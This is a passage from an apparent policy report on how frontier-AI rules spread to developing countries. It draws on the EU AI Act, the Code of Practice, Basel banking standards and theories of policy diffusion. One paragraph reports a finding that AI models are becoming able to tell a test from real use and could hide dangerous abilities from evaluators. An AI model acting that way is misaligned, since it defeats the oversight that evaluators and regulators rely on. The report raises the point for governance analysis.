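ITIF argues that GDPR-style laws have harmed the developing countries that adopted them by restricting the flow of data across borders, forcing small companies to spend money on compliance, and requiring a specialised regulator that a poor country struggles to pay for. In ITIF's account, Kenya's relaxed approach had encouraged start-ups until 2019, when it took many of its rules from Europe although the African Union had its own data protection convention.

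Some of the evidence that copying the GDPR causes economic losses is weak. ITIF cites a study concluding that growing restrictions on data cut gross output by 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. Copies of the GDPR can hardly have caused these losses, because the GDPR applied only from May 2018, South Africa could not enforce the main duties in its data protection law until 2021, and Indonesia had no general data protection law until 2022.

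ITIF also blames GDPR-style laws for requirements to store data inside a country, which are costly where electricity and data centres are scarce. The GDPR restricts transfers abroad but does not require anyone to store data in Europe, so a government that adds a local storage rule goes further than the text it copied. ITIF thinks the new law in Kenya probably made matters worse for the country's public data portal, which went offline, but it also mentions a shortage of resources and confusion over which institution was responsible. The African Union's convention was not much of an alternative, because it did not enter into force until 2023.

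The argument about capacity is stronger. A data protection authority needs lawyers and technical staff whom other parts of government also want, and a small company pays proportionally more for compliance than Google does. But most of the people a data protection law protects live in the country that passed it, whereas anti-money-laundering rules in a place like Vanuatu mostly benefit people abroad. Any fair estimate of the costs to Kenya would also have to count the Worldcoin ruling's benefit to Kenyans.

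### Why the AI Act gives governments less reason to copy it

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. The closest thing is Article 39, under which testing bodies in a foreign country can assess high-risk AI systems for the EU market if their country has an agreement with the EU. The article concerns the testing bodies, not the country's AI law, and does not affect the duties of providers of general-purpose models. If Kenya copied the whole Act, a Kenyan company selling in Germany would still have the same duties in the EU.

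A government therefore needs some other reason to copy the Act, which may be part of why CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that few have done so.

The Act is also difficult to copy well. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes it as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards inside. A legislature can translate the statute in a few weeks. But European standards bodies write the standards, so a developing country that copies the Act must either adopt whatever those bodies decide or pay to develop its own. The provisions on general-purpose AI were added late in the drafting and depart from the rest of the Act's framework. A state that copies them without the Code of Practice gets a duty to "mitigate" systemic risk but very little guidance on how a developer should do it.

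Crum describes Almada and Radu's worry that countries copying the Act would also copy a weakness in it. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, but it relies on methods from product safety law, which suit a defective machine better than a violation of someone's rights. The objection matters less for frontier risk, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers life and health, and product safety law was always meant to prevent that kind of danger.

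### Whether safeguards travel with the model

Even if no government copied the Act, people in Kenya or Peru would benefit if developers built their models to EU standards and sold the same models everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 before the Act passed, Siegmann and Anderljung expected both this de facto effect and a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They thought the de facto effect was most likely for high-risk systems from large American companies. The current dispute is about whether developers can comply with the Act in the EU while selling models that don't meet its standards elsewhere.

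Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that the EU AI Act usually gives companies less reason than the GDPR did to follow EU rules worldwide. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning, companies had to rebuild their systems for collecting and storing data to comply with the GDPR, and then saved nothing by running a weaker system elsewhere. Under the AI Act, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork. European customers get full risk assessments and disclosures, and others get whatever their own law requires. Preparing separate paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself, but he thinks this will shape what developers do only if the EU specifies the requirements early enough.

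M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, made the opposite case in October 2025 and argued that the EU's Code of Practice becomes the worldwide minimum for the developers that sign it. On this view, the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the products companies build with it, and making a different model for each market would be very expensive. Schwab and colleagues also describe this argument.

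The Code's contents partly support each of them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a developer must assess a model's systemic risks before it releases the model in the EU or makes a significant update, and must reduce any that it finds unacceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives filtering and cleaning the training data as an example of how. But developers also use safeguards that work outside the model, and they must send reports to the European AI Office. These differ greatly in how easily a developer could confine them to Europe:

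| Measure | What confining it to the EU would take | What a user in Lagos gets |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Training a second model | The same protection |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Maintaining two versions of the model | Probably the same protection |
| Filters that check questions and answers | Changing a setting | The same protection if the developer leaves the filter on |
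| Securing the model against theft | Weaker security for copies outside the EU, which a thief could then target | The same protection |
| Reports on risks and incidents | Sending them only to the AI Office | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them |

Iradukunda is right about training data. A second training run for a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no developer would pay that to sell a more dangerous model in Nigeria. Christoph is right about the reports. Filters are the hard case because a developer could switch them off outside Europe at almost no cost, as Apple could with its app stores.

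Whether a company treats countries differently also depends on what it would gain. Meta treated Brazilians differently from Europeans because it wanted Brazilians' posts. A developer that removed its biological weapons filter in Nigeria would save a little computing power but risk contributing to a disaster that could spread to its own country. So developers will probably leave such filters on everywhere. They have more reason to vary a safeguard by country when it annoys paying customers by blocking too many harmless questions, or when it delays a release.

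But a safeguard that applies worldwide is not necessarily a product of the Brussels effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published their own safety frameworks before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If one of them blocks dangerous questions about pathogens from users in Lagos, it may be following its own policy or preparing for a law in California. The clearest evidence for the Brussels effect would be a safeguard that a developer added because of the Code and also applied outside Europe. This could happen, since the Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices", according to CSET.

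The timing of the rules makes it less likely in the short run. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in September 2026 that many of the issues most important to AI providers were still unclear. Christoph's condition was that the EU specify its requirements early, and a developer planning a training run today can't build in a requirement the EU has yet to explain.

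### What companies have done so far

Developers can also respond to EU rules by keeping a model out of Europe. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI looked at 375 large language models and found that 11 percent had reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but warned that enforcement could change this.

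These figures count against the claim that the GDPR is non-divisible. Around 40 models were available elsewhere before they reached Europe, if they reached it at all, so their developers evidently found it worthwhile to treat Europe separately. The comparison with the UK may understate the GDPR's role, since the UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU. Still, nearly nine in ten models came out in Europe without delay. Developers seem to find it hard to give up the European market, as Bradford's theory predicts.

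Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports the results of a broader survey by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, covering 2,973 companies around the world. These companies mostly use AI and do not build frontier models. Only 13 percent had a formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53 percent referred to the EU AI Act, and 47 percent of those that did were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based".

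If anything, that overstates the Act's influence outside the EU. The percentages work out to about 96 companies outside the EU, or 3 percent of the sample. About a third were American, and roughly a quarter were from non-EU European countries such as the UK and Switzerland. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. But the Act covers any company whose AI systems are used in the EU, so many of them were probably preparing to obey a law that binds them. A reference to the Act in a company document is also weak evidence of what the company does. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

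For frontier developers, the best available indication is the European Commission's public list of who has signed the Code. When the list first appeared, in August 2025, it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. However, they can do so in their own way, and Iradukunda's argument covers only the signatories.

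This gap matters a good deal for developing states. If a start-up in Nairobi downloads a model from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek and runs it on its own computers, it gets the safeguards the developer trained into the model but not any filters the developer runs on its own servers. The start-up can also retrain the model to remove some of those safeguards. The EU could restrict the model in its own market, but the copy in Nairobi would keep working.

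Crum doubts that the Brussels effect is the right theory for AI. Regulators understood the risks to privacy fairly well when they wrote the GDPR, while the risks of AI are much more uncertain. The AI Act reflects this by setting out procedures and leaving much of the substance open. Crum therefore expects "experimentalist governance", in which many governments try different rules, watch each other's results and copy selectively. This is close to what Simmons and colleagues call "learning".

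Part of Crum's argument doesn't fit frontier models well. Crum expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, which makes it easier for one regulator to influence all of them. Crum may be right about the next decade, but experimentalist governance can't explain bills that governments drafted in 2024 or 2025, because it depends on observing results and there were hardly any at the time.

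Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests that EU rules could help other countries if frontier developers wrote their safety reports under the Code in a form that other regulators can use. At present, a report written for the AI Office would be hard to reuse in Ottawa or Singapore because regulators have not agreed on how to test models or describe the results. Christoph wants every report to include a standard summary of which version of the model the testers examined, how much access they had, what methods they used to draw out dangerous abilities, and which hazards they covered.

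This would make the divisibility of paperwork an advantage for poorer states. Once a developer has written such a report for the EU, sending a copy to Kenya costs almost nothing. Kenya already belongs to the international network of evaluation bodies, which Christoph would like to agree on the reports' minimum contents. A Kenyan official could then read the testers' findings without paying to repeat the tests, though the developer would still need a reason to send the report.

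## Reputation and expert networks: how Basel bank rules spread

Governments sometimes adopt an international rule even though nobody would punish them for ignoring it. Bank regulation is the best-documented case. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the world's largest financial centres, writes rules for big international banks such as JP Morgan. In principle, only the Committee's 28 member jurisdictions have to apply them. These include Brazil, India and South Africa, but not Kenya, Nigeria, Chile or Peru.

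The first set of rules, Basel I (1988), required a bank to hold capital, the money its owners lose before its depositors do, worth at least 8 percent of its loans, with safer loans counting for less. A bank needed $8 million for $100 million of business loans, and usually $4 million for the same amount of home loans. Basel II (2004) covered more kinds of risk and let banks calculate some of them with their own statistical models. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee agreed on Basel III, which requires more capital and adds rules on liquidity, meaning how easily a bank can raise cash. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) repeats a comparison by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England: a clerk could work out a bank's capital under Basel I on an envelope, whereas a large bank under Basel II could easily need more than 200 million calculations.

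Few central banks in poor countries have the staff to check that kind of work. In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, advised countries with few supervisors or few international ties to start with the basic principles of supervision and add the advanced capital rules at their own pace. Many countries adopted the advanced rules faster than this advice suggested.

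### The Oxford study

Emily Jones, a political scientist at Oxford, led a four-year project to find out why. Her team chose low- and lower-middle-income countries because their small, mostly domestic banks make them the least likely to want Basel II or III. The team studied eleven cases, one of them a union of eight West African states (WAEMU) that share banking rules. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bank employees and experts, and traced each government's decisions back to the late 1990s. They also counted how many of the 18 components of Basel II and III each regulator had written into its rules.

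In 2015 only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had adopted any. By January 2019 only Ethiopia had adopted none:

| Case | Who led | Components adopted (of 18) | Jones's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Politicians, later regulators and banks | 14 | Ambitious |
| Rwanda | Politicians | 10 | Ambitious |
| WAEMU | Regional central bank, encouraged by the IMF | 10 | Ambitious |
| Ghana | Politicians | 8 | Ambitious |
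| Tanzania | Regulators | 8 | Selective |
| Kenya | Regulators | 7 | Selective |
| Nigeria | Regulators | 6 | On paper, not enforced |
| Bolivia | Regulators | 5 | Selective |
| Angola | Politicians | 5 | On paper, not enforced |
| Vietnam | Politicians | 3 | On paper, not enforced |
| Ethiopia | Politicians | 0 | None |

"Ambitious" means that the regulator adopted at least one of the harder components, such as the liquidity rules. The average number adopted was about seven of the 18. Nigeria had adopted more components than Bolivia but did not enforce them, so the count is a poor measure of how well a country supervises its banks.

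Jones's eleven countries were not unusually keen to adopt the standards at the start. The Global Economic Governance Programme's *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption* reports that 26 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries surveyed (58 percent) were already applying some part of the newer standards in 2015, compared with three of Jones's eleven. The selection of enthusiastic countries is therefore unlikely to explain the rapid change by 2019.

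### Why regulators adopted the rules

Concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting Basel rules, according to Jones. Some politicians wanted to turn their capital into a financial centre and thought that the newest rules would impress foreign investors. In Ghana, support for the rules depended on which party was in office. The New Patriotic Party wanted the country to be West Africa's financial hub and pushed Basel forward, while its rival cared more about directing credit to industry and supporting local banks. Iran, which was not one of the eleven cases, had the same motive. Three days after economic sanctions ended in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to move quickly on the latest Basel rules because foreign lenders distrusted Iranian banks.

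Banks that want to expand abroad have a similar problem. If a Nigerian bank applies for a licence in another country, the regulator there can't easily judge how well officials in Abuja supervise the bank, but it knows what Basel II is. Nigeria's large banks supported adopting the standard partly for this reason.

Regulators also meet each other constantly, at conferences and when they jointly supervise banks that operate in several countries. VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018), a summary of the project's findings, describes officials who recognised the flaws of Basel II and III but still called them "the gold standard". Vietnamese regulators wanted a common language with the home supervisors of foreign banks. In Bolivia, regulators with close ties to their foreign peers wrote much of Basel II into a 2013 law, under a left-wing government that had little interest in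 attracting foreign capital. Politicians then added interest rate caps and lending targets to the law.

The IMF and the World Bank were less consistent than their 2011 advice suggests. Their formal assessments of a country's financial system cover only the basic principles of supervision, but the Oxford researchers found that both institutions had encouraged regulators to adopt Basel II and III, sometimes with explicit recommendations. In WAEMU, the IMF encouraged the regional central bank, and national governments and local banks played almost no part.

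Countries also had reasons to refuse. Governments that direct credit to favoured industries dislike rules that treat this as a distortion, and politicians who use banks to reward allies dislike strict supervision of any kind. Some regulators doubted that the rules suited their country, and small local banks objected to the cost. Foreign banks mostly adapted to whatever rules they found, although the team had expected them to lobby for Basel to burden local competitors. Ethiopia, the one country that refused altogether, had few banking ties abroad and a government that wanted to control lending, following the example of South Korea and its neighbours when they industrialised.

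An official who adopts Basel III because respected regulators have it fits the definition of mimicry, while a minister who adopts it to attract investors from a rival financial centre is closer to what Simmons and colleagues call competition. Angola was under something like coercion. A balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and falling oil prices from 2014 left its banks badly in need of their foreign connections, and the government could no longer ignore international standards.

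Learning also played some part. Nigeria's regulators believed that Basel II and III were the best way to manage risk in a large and internationally connected banking sector. In earlier statistical work, Jones and Alexandra Zeitz also found that countries with more developed financial sectors adopted more of the rules, as one would expect if regulators considered whether the rules suited their banks. Jones is right that financial development can't explain why countries at a similar level responded so differently, but the result does mean that reputation is only part of the explanation. The team also built its theory from the same eleven cases it explains, so the theory still needs to be tested on other countries.

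### When adopting part of a standard makes sense

Jones and Zeitz (2017), in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, call adoption outside the Basel Committee "shallow and highly selective". Of 100 non-member jurisdictions surveyed in 2015, 90 had adopted at least part of Basel II or were doing so, and 81 had taken steps towards Basel III. But regulators mostly chose the easier parts, such as the standard formulas for risk, and left out the rules that let banks use their own models.

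Shallow adoption, which leaves out parts of the Basel rules, is often sensible. Many rich countries apply the full set only to their largest banks. The central bank of the Philippines changed the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized businesses so that banks would keep making them. Kenya wrote liquidity rules that are simpler than those in Basel III and, according to VoxEU, arguably better suited to Kenyan banks. Tanzania set different requirements for development banks.

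Tailoring of this sort seems to differ from evasion in that the regulator can give a reason for the change based on the country's banks or its own staff, and it enforces the rules it kept. Nigeria fails on enforcement. Its regulators sincerely favoured Basel II but did not enforce it strictly, because that would have forced them to intervene in several fragile banks, which employed many people and lent to local businesses. In Angola the obstacle was political, since banks lent to well-connected people, often without collateral.

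Jones suggests that regulators gain about as much reputation from adopting some of the rules as from adopting all of them. A small central bank can therefore leave out the parts it can't supervise without losing much reputation. But if foreign investors don't check whether a country has adopted three components or fourteen, they probably don't check whether anyone enforces them either, so reputation gives a government very little reason to make the rules work.

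### Form without function

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) gives a more general account of why governments keep laws and agencies that don't do their job. It starts from the fact that every public organisation needs its funders' support. An organisation can earn this support by visibly doing its job, or by resembling organisations elsewhere that do theirs. If funders reward results, managers have a reason to experiment. If funders can't measure results, or don't ask about them, copying is easier and safer. A manager who tries something new then takes a risk for no reward, and front-line staff do the minimum that the rules require.

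Donors often make this worse by counting the laws a government passes and the training sessions it holds. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a modern courthouse for millions of dollars. Judges used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases was growing. In India, a national programme paid for more teachers, better buildings and more training. Researchers visited rural schools in several states in 1996 and found 48 percent of teachers absent. When they returned in 2008, their preliminary figure was the same.

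Mozambique is a milder case. It reformed its public finances so thoroughly that donors rated its system above those of every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. On the donors' scale, its laws and procedures averaged a B, while officials' use of them averaged a C. Officials in the ministries complained that the system required management skills they lacked, and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

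A new agency can also fail because it is given too much to do too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". For example, a ministry might open an AI office with six staff, under a law copied from a richer country that requires them to review every developer's risk assessment, audit high-risk systems and investigate serious incidents, all within a year. If the first few developers send hundreds of pages each, the office can't read them, so it approves everything, and companies soon notice. The staff never learn to review a small number of assessments properly, and the politicians who supported the office lose interest.

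The usual remedies tend to repeat the mistake. A government writes a better law that is just as hard to carry out, or trains officials who return to an overloaded office. A donor may set up a separate unit that works well but costs too much to copy across the country. Pritchett and colleagues are more hopeful about aid that lets the government choose its methods and that a donor pays only after an independent check shows results.

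### Whether function can follow form

Pritchett and colleagues raise the objection that if we know what a good organisation looks like, we should introduce it as soon as possible. They accept this for problems with one technical solution, such as a cheap vaccine, but argue that good schools, courts and regulators do not all look alike. The Netherlands, for example, gets at least average results for a rich country by paying for pupils to attend schools of their choice, without the large central school service that other rich countries have. Colonial governments set up identical organisations in different places and got very different results.

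This is a convincing reply to the claim that there is one right form, but a less convincing one to the claim that even an imperfect law gives officials powers they can use as their capacity grows. Brazil's data protection authority started small, but it already had the legal power it needed when it acted against Meta.

Tanzania is a second, weaker example. From 1991 to 2008 it promised to follow the Basel standards but mostly didn't enforce them. It began to take them seriously in 2009, under a new central bank governor. Jones credits the change to the governor's international connections and a regional agreement to align banking rules. The objection succeeds only if the earlier promises made the later work easier, and nothing suggests that they did.

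Waiting for weak institutions to improve can also take a very long time. Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long countries would need to reach Singapore's level of state capability if they continued at their average pace since independence. Nigeria would need 198 years, and the fifteen weakest countries would need an average of 672. These straight-line projections aren't forecasts, since Singapore itself improved far faster, but they count against the idea that weak institutions strengthen on their own.

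Frontier-risk provisions may be more likely to succeed than rural schools. Teaching depends on millions of daily encounters between teachers and pupils, whereas a small, skilled office could deal with every frontier developer. The main difficulty would be finding the skilled staff. A copied law could help such an office if it starts with a few duties, such as requiring developers to hand over test results on request.

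### Summits and the evaluation network

AI officials now meet their foreign counterparts much as bank regulators do. The first large summit, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was about frontier risk. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among the governments that signed its declaration, which warned of possibly catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi covered a wider range of subjects, and the New Delhi meeting, in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) credits the summits with progress towards national AI safety institutes but criticises the lack of leadership from developing countries at the early summits.

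The summits also produced a body of shared evidence. The second International AI Safety Report (2026) came out just before the New Delhi meeting. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. One of its findings was that models are becoming able to tell a test from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. In September, a government security official and the British High Commissioner took part in a meeting at Daystar University in Kenya to discuss the report's findings. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reported that Kenya's national AI policy was still in draft at the time.

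Kenyan officials therefore do learn about frontier risk through expert networks. But the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. An official can learn from it that models may behave differently when they are being tested, but not whether a reporting duty in California has made anyone safer. A government that understands the danger may therefore still copy its response from someone else.

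The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest AI equivalent to the Basel Committee. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and stresses public trust and adoption.

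Membership in the international AI safety network brings prestige. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* described Kenya as the network's only African member. Philip Thigo, the president's technology envoy, also gave a practical reason for joining. He said in KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* that the network would share knowledge and prevent fragmented rules that could hold back innovation. Both reasons are plausible, and the Basel cases suggest that officials often have both.

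The network provides guidance on testing but no model law for states to adopt. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, for outside organisations that evaluate AI systems. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the document's subjects as choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full capabilities, and keeping proper records. The network's material presents frontier risk as a technical problem. In one of three accompanying papers, for example, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should explain their methods but withhold sensitive material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

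Singapore and France wrote the other two papers. France's, on testing with limited resources, is probably the most useful to Kenya. It advises evaluators to decide first whose decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with cheap tests and go further only if these find something. This is nearly the opposite of premature load bearing. But better testing methods give an evaluation body no power over a developer.

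### UN advisers, a European treaty and regional strategies

UN agencies reach many more developing countries than the evaluation network does. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has been using its AI readiness assessment in more than fifty countries. A consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team drawn from ministries, universities, companies and civil society, and it results in a country report and a roadmap of suggested reforms. UNESCO can also advise quite directly on what a policy says. In Chile, it worked with the government and a consultancy for a year and recommended changes to the national AI policy.

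UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) covers law, society, science, the economy and infrastructure. The questions range from data protection and Indigenous languages to the number of top-ranked data-science competitors per head. For almost every law or policy, UNESCO also asks whether anyone has assessed its effects, which is a much better question than whether it exists. No question concerns dangerous capabilities or the most capable models. The closest is whether regulators or courts can demand information about how an AI system works internally. UNESCO launched the method in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, which helps explain the gap.

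The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs a parallel service. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments, with ten more under way, and is mainly about how governments buy AI and come to depend on its suppliers. UNDP tells governments that an assessment offers them "political value" and reinforces their institutions' credibility, and it also promises technical insight. Advisers rarely advertise the reputational benefit so openly. The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) also has a framework, which covers infrastructure, skills, data, governance and innovation, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* (2026).

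Companies pay for some of the advice. In its annual report, the Global Center on AI Governance, which works on African AI policy, lists Google beside a project to train African data protection authorities. It lists Meta beside one on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Both companies would have to obey the resulting rules, though this doesn't show that either influenced the advice. This is roughly similar to Basel, where large Nigerian banks supported the standards they would have to meet.

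The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding AI convention that states outside Europe can join. It opened for signature in September 2024. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, according to Okolo and Raji. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories. Uruguay is the only one from Latin America, and none is from Africa.

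The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including three from the organisation's member states. The EU ratified it in May 2026 but is not a member state, so at least three members still have to ratify it. The convention covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special category for the most capable models. Parties can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". A developing state could therefore ratify the convention without placing any new duty on a frontier developer.

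Regional strategies borrow from abroad to very different degrees. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten of UNESCO's principles in their Santiago Declaration of October 2023. The 2024 guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) contains seven principles similar to the OECD's and risk-assessment templates for companies. The guide also sorts AI systems by how much human control they need.

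The African Union's strategy, also from 2024, is more original. Dozens of African experts contributed to it, and it covers four classes of risk: harm to the environment, system failures such as bias and leaks of personal data, structural harm such as unemployment, and damage to African values. As Okolo and Raji point out, mining and oil spills have given African governments good reason to worry about the environment. None of the four classes is specifically about severe harm from the most capable models. The drafters evidently had other priorities, rather than having failed to keep up.

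Basel's networks gave regulators a complete rulebook, down to the risk weight for each kind of loan. In AI, by contrast, officials hear about frontier risk from the summits, the safety report and the evaluation network, none of which supplies legal clauses. The advisers who help write national policies rarely mention frontier risk. So if a bill in a developing state contains a detailed duty for frontier developers, the drafters probably took it from a foreign statute or wrote it themselves.

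## Learning, and how to tell it from mimicry

Officials who copy a clause from a foreign statute may have seen it work abroad, or they may want their law to look like the EU's. The wording can be the same in both cases, so to tell learning from mimicry, one first needs a clear idea of how a government that was learning would behave.

### A government that learns

Political scientists often model learning as Bayesian updating, probability theory's rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, explains it with smoking bans. Some ministers expect a ban to reduce smoking, while others expect people to smoke just as much elsewhere. When figures arrive from countries that already have bans, each minister revises their opinion towards the figures. They revise it more if the figures agree with one another and less if they started with a firm opinion.

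The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a rule works divided by the probability that it doesn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what the government believed before it saw the evidence, and the posterior odds what it should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the rule works than if it fails. At a ratio of 1 the evidence is equally likely either way, so it teaches the government nothing. The government then adopts the rule if

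probability of success × benefit > cost

In an invented example, a government is considering a rule requiring developers to report serious AI incidents. It thinks the rule has a 0.3 chance of working, so its prior odds are 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43. It values a working rule at 10 and puts the cost at 4.

| Evidence from abroad | Odds | Probability | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
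| None | 0.43 | 0.30 | 3.0 | Does not adopt |
| Two clear successes (ratio 2 each) | 1.71 | 0.63 | 6.3 | Adopts |
| Two uninformative cases (ratio 1.05 each) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 3.2 | Does not adopt |

One clear success would have been enough, since this government adopts at any probability above 0.4.

Suppose that the chance of an AI disaster in any year is 5 percent without an effective rule, and that an effective rule would remove it entirely. A year with no disaster is then certain if the rule works and 95 percent likely if it doesn't, so it is about 1.05 times as likely if the rule works (1 divided by 0.95). The government would need nine or ten such years before it adopted the rule. Smoking bans are much easier to learn from, because cigarette sales respond within months.

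Passing a rule can also be far easier than running it. If the government only has to hold a vote, and the cost falls to 1, it adopts immediately without having learned anything, because the expected benefit of 0.3 × 10 = 3 already exceeds the cost. Adoption is therefore poor evidence of learning when a rule is easy to pass, as most national strategies and voluntary codes are. And a government that gains reputation from the vote itself, as many of the Basel adopters did, may pass a rule it expects to fail.

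Governments can also treat another state's decision to adopt a rule as evidence before the rule has produced any results. Suppose the EU is 1.5 times as likely to adopt a rule that works as one that doesn't. Its adoption of a rule then raises the invented government's probability that the rule works from 0.3 to 0.39, just short of what it needs. If ten states of similar skill had each examined the rule independently and adopted it, the probability would be 0.96. But if nine of them copied the EU, their decisions add no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.39.

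Economists call this problem an information cascade. The mistake is easy to make with frontier rules because a small group of experts influenced several of the leading texts. Deferring to a competent regulator can be reasonable, but it isn't learning as defined here, which requires results.

### Shortcuts

Few ministries calculate anything like this. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argued that officials do try to learn but rely on mental shortcuts, a pattern known as bounded learning. One of his main cases was Chile's 1981 pension privatisation, which many Latin American governments later followed.

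Meseguer and Gilardi (2009), in *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?*, describe three mental shortcuts in Kurt Weyland's account of pension reform. Officials turned to Chile's bold reform, which was close to home, instead of surveying pension systems around the world (availability). They declared it a success on a very short record (representativeness). Then they stayed close to the Chilean design even where their own country's needs differed (anchoring).

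The short record misled them. Gilardi notes that savings in Chile had risen dramatically mainly for reasons other than private pensions. Private pensions also proved much harder to set up than expected.

Governments with more expertise copied less closely. Costa Rica and Brazil had skilled officials in their social ministries, who adapted the Chilean model to their own countries. In Bolivia and El Salvador, generalists from the finance ministries led the discussion and changed less. A ministry with no AI engineers may therefore copy a foreign text closely even when it is sincerely trying to learn.

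Meseguer and Gilardi are only partly persuaded by Weyland. He chose a reform that spread explosively, which makes it a poor guide to the many reforms that don't. By his own account, enthusiasm faded as evidence of the costs came in, and some later reformers looked as far away as Latvia and Sweden for improvements. Careful but slow learners would do much the same. Meseguer and Gilardi suggest that bounded learning may adequately describe the short term, which is all there has been so far for frontier AI rules.

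Bounded learning is hard to distinguish from mimicry because officials follow prestigious countries in both cases. Bounded learners do so because they think a prestigious country's experience is informative, while mimics want some of its status. The two should respond differently to bad news. If Chile's private pension scheme had collapsed, a bounded learner would have lost interest, but a mimic would have carried on for as long as such schemes were respectable.

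Politicians also learn from a policy's political results. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, give the example of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where 65.4 percent of voters approved a ban on burqas. Almost nobody in Ticino wears one except rich tourists, but politicians in other cantons quickly proposed bans of their own after seeing that the idea was popular. Similarly, a government could learn from California that a frontier AI law can pass, without learning whether it makes anyone safer.

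### Comparing many countries

Statistical studies try to work out motives from the order in which countries adopt a policy. The researcher takes all the countries that don't yet have it and estimates how quickly each is likely to adopt. A simple version looks like this:

adoption rate = baseline × exp(a × domestic conditions + b₁ × rivals + b₂ × donors + b₃ × networks + b₄ × results)

The exponential function, exp, just keeps the rate above zero. The first three terms after domestic conditions are averages of what other countries had done by the previous year, each weighted by a different tie between states. The last term measures how well the policy seemed to work where it was in force.

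In Gilardi's example, a country that exports coffee to Europe signs investment treaties when other coffee exporters do, but not when countries that sell steel to North America do. A large b₁ with the other three near zero would therefore suggest competition.

| Tie | Whose example counts most | Mechanism it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade rivals | Countries selling the same goods to the same buyers | Competition | Rivals are often neighbours with similar problems |
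| Shared donors | Countries relying on the same lender or aid agency | Coercion | The donor's staff persuaded officials |
| Shared networks | Countries in the same expert bodies | Mimicry | Officials exchanged evidence at meetings |
| Observed results | Countries where the policy did well | Learning | Officials noticed only the results they liked |

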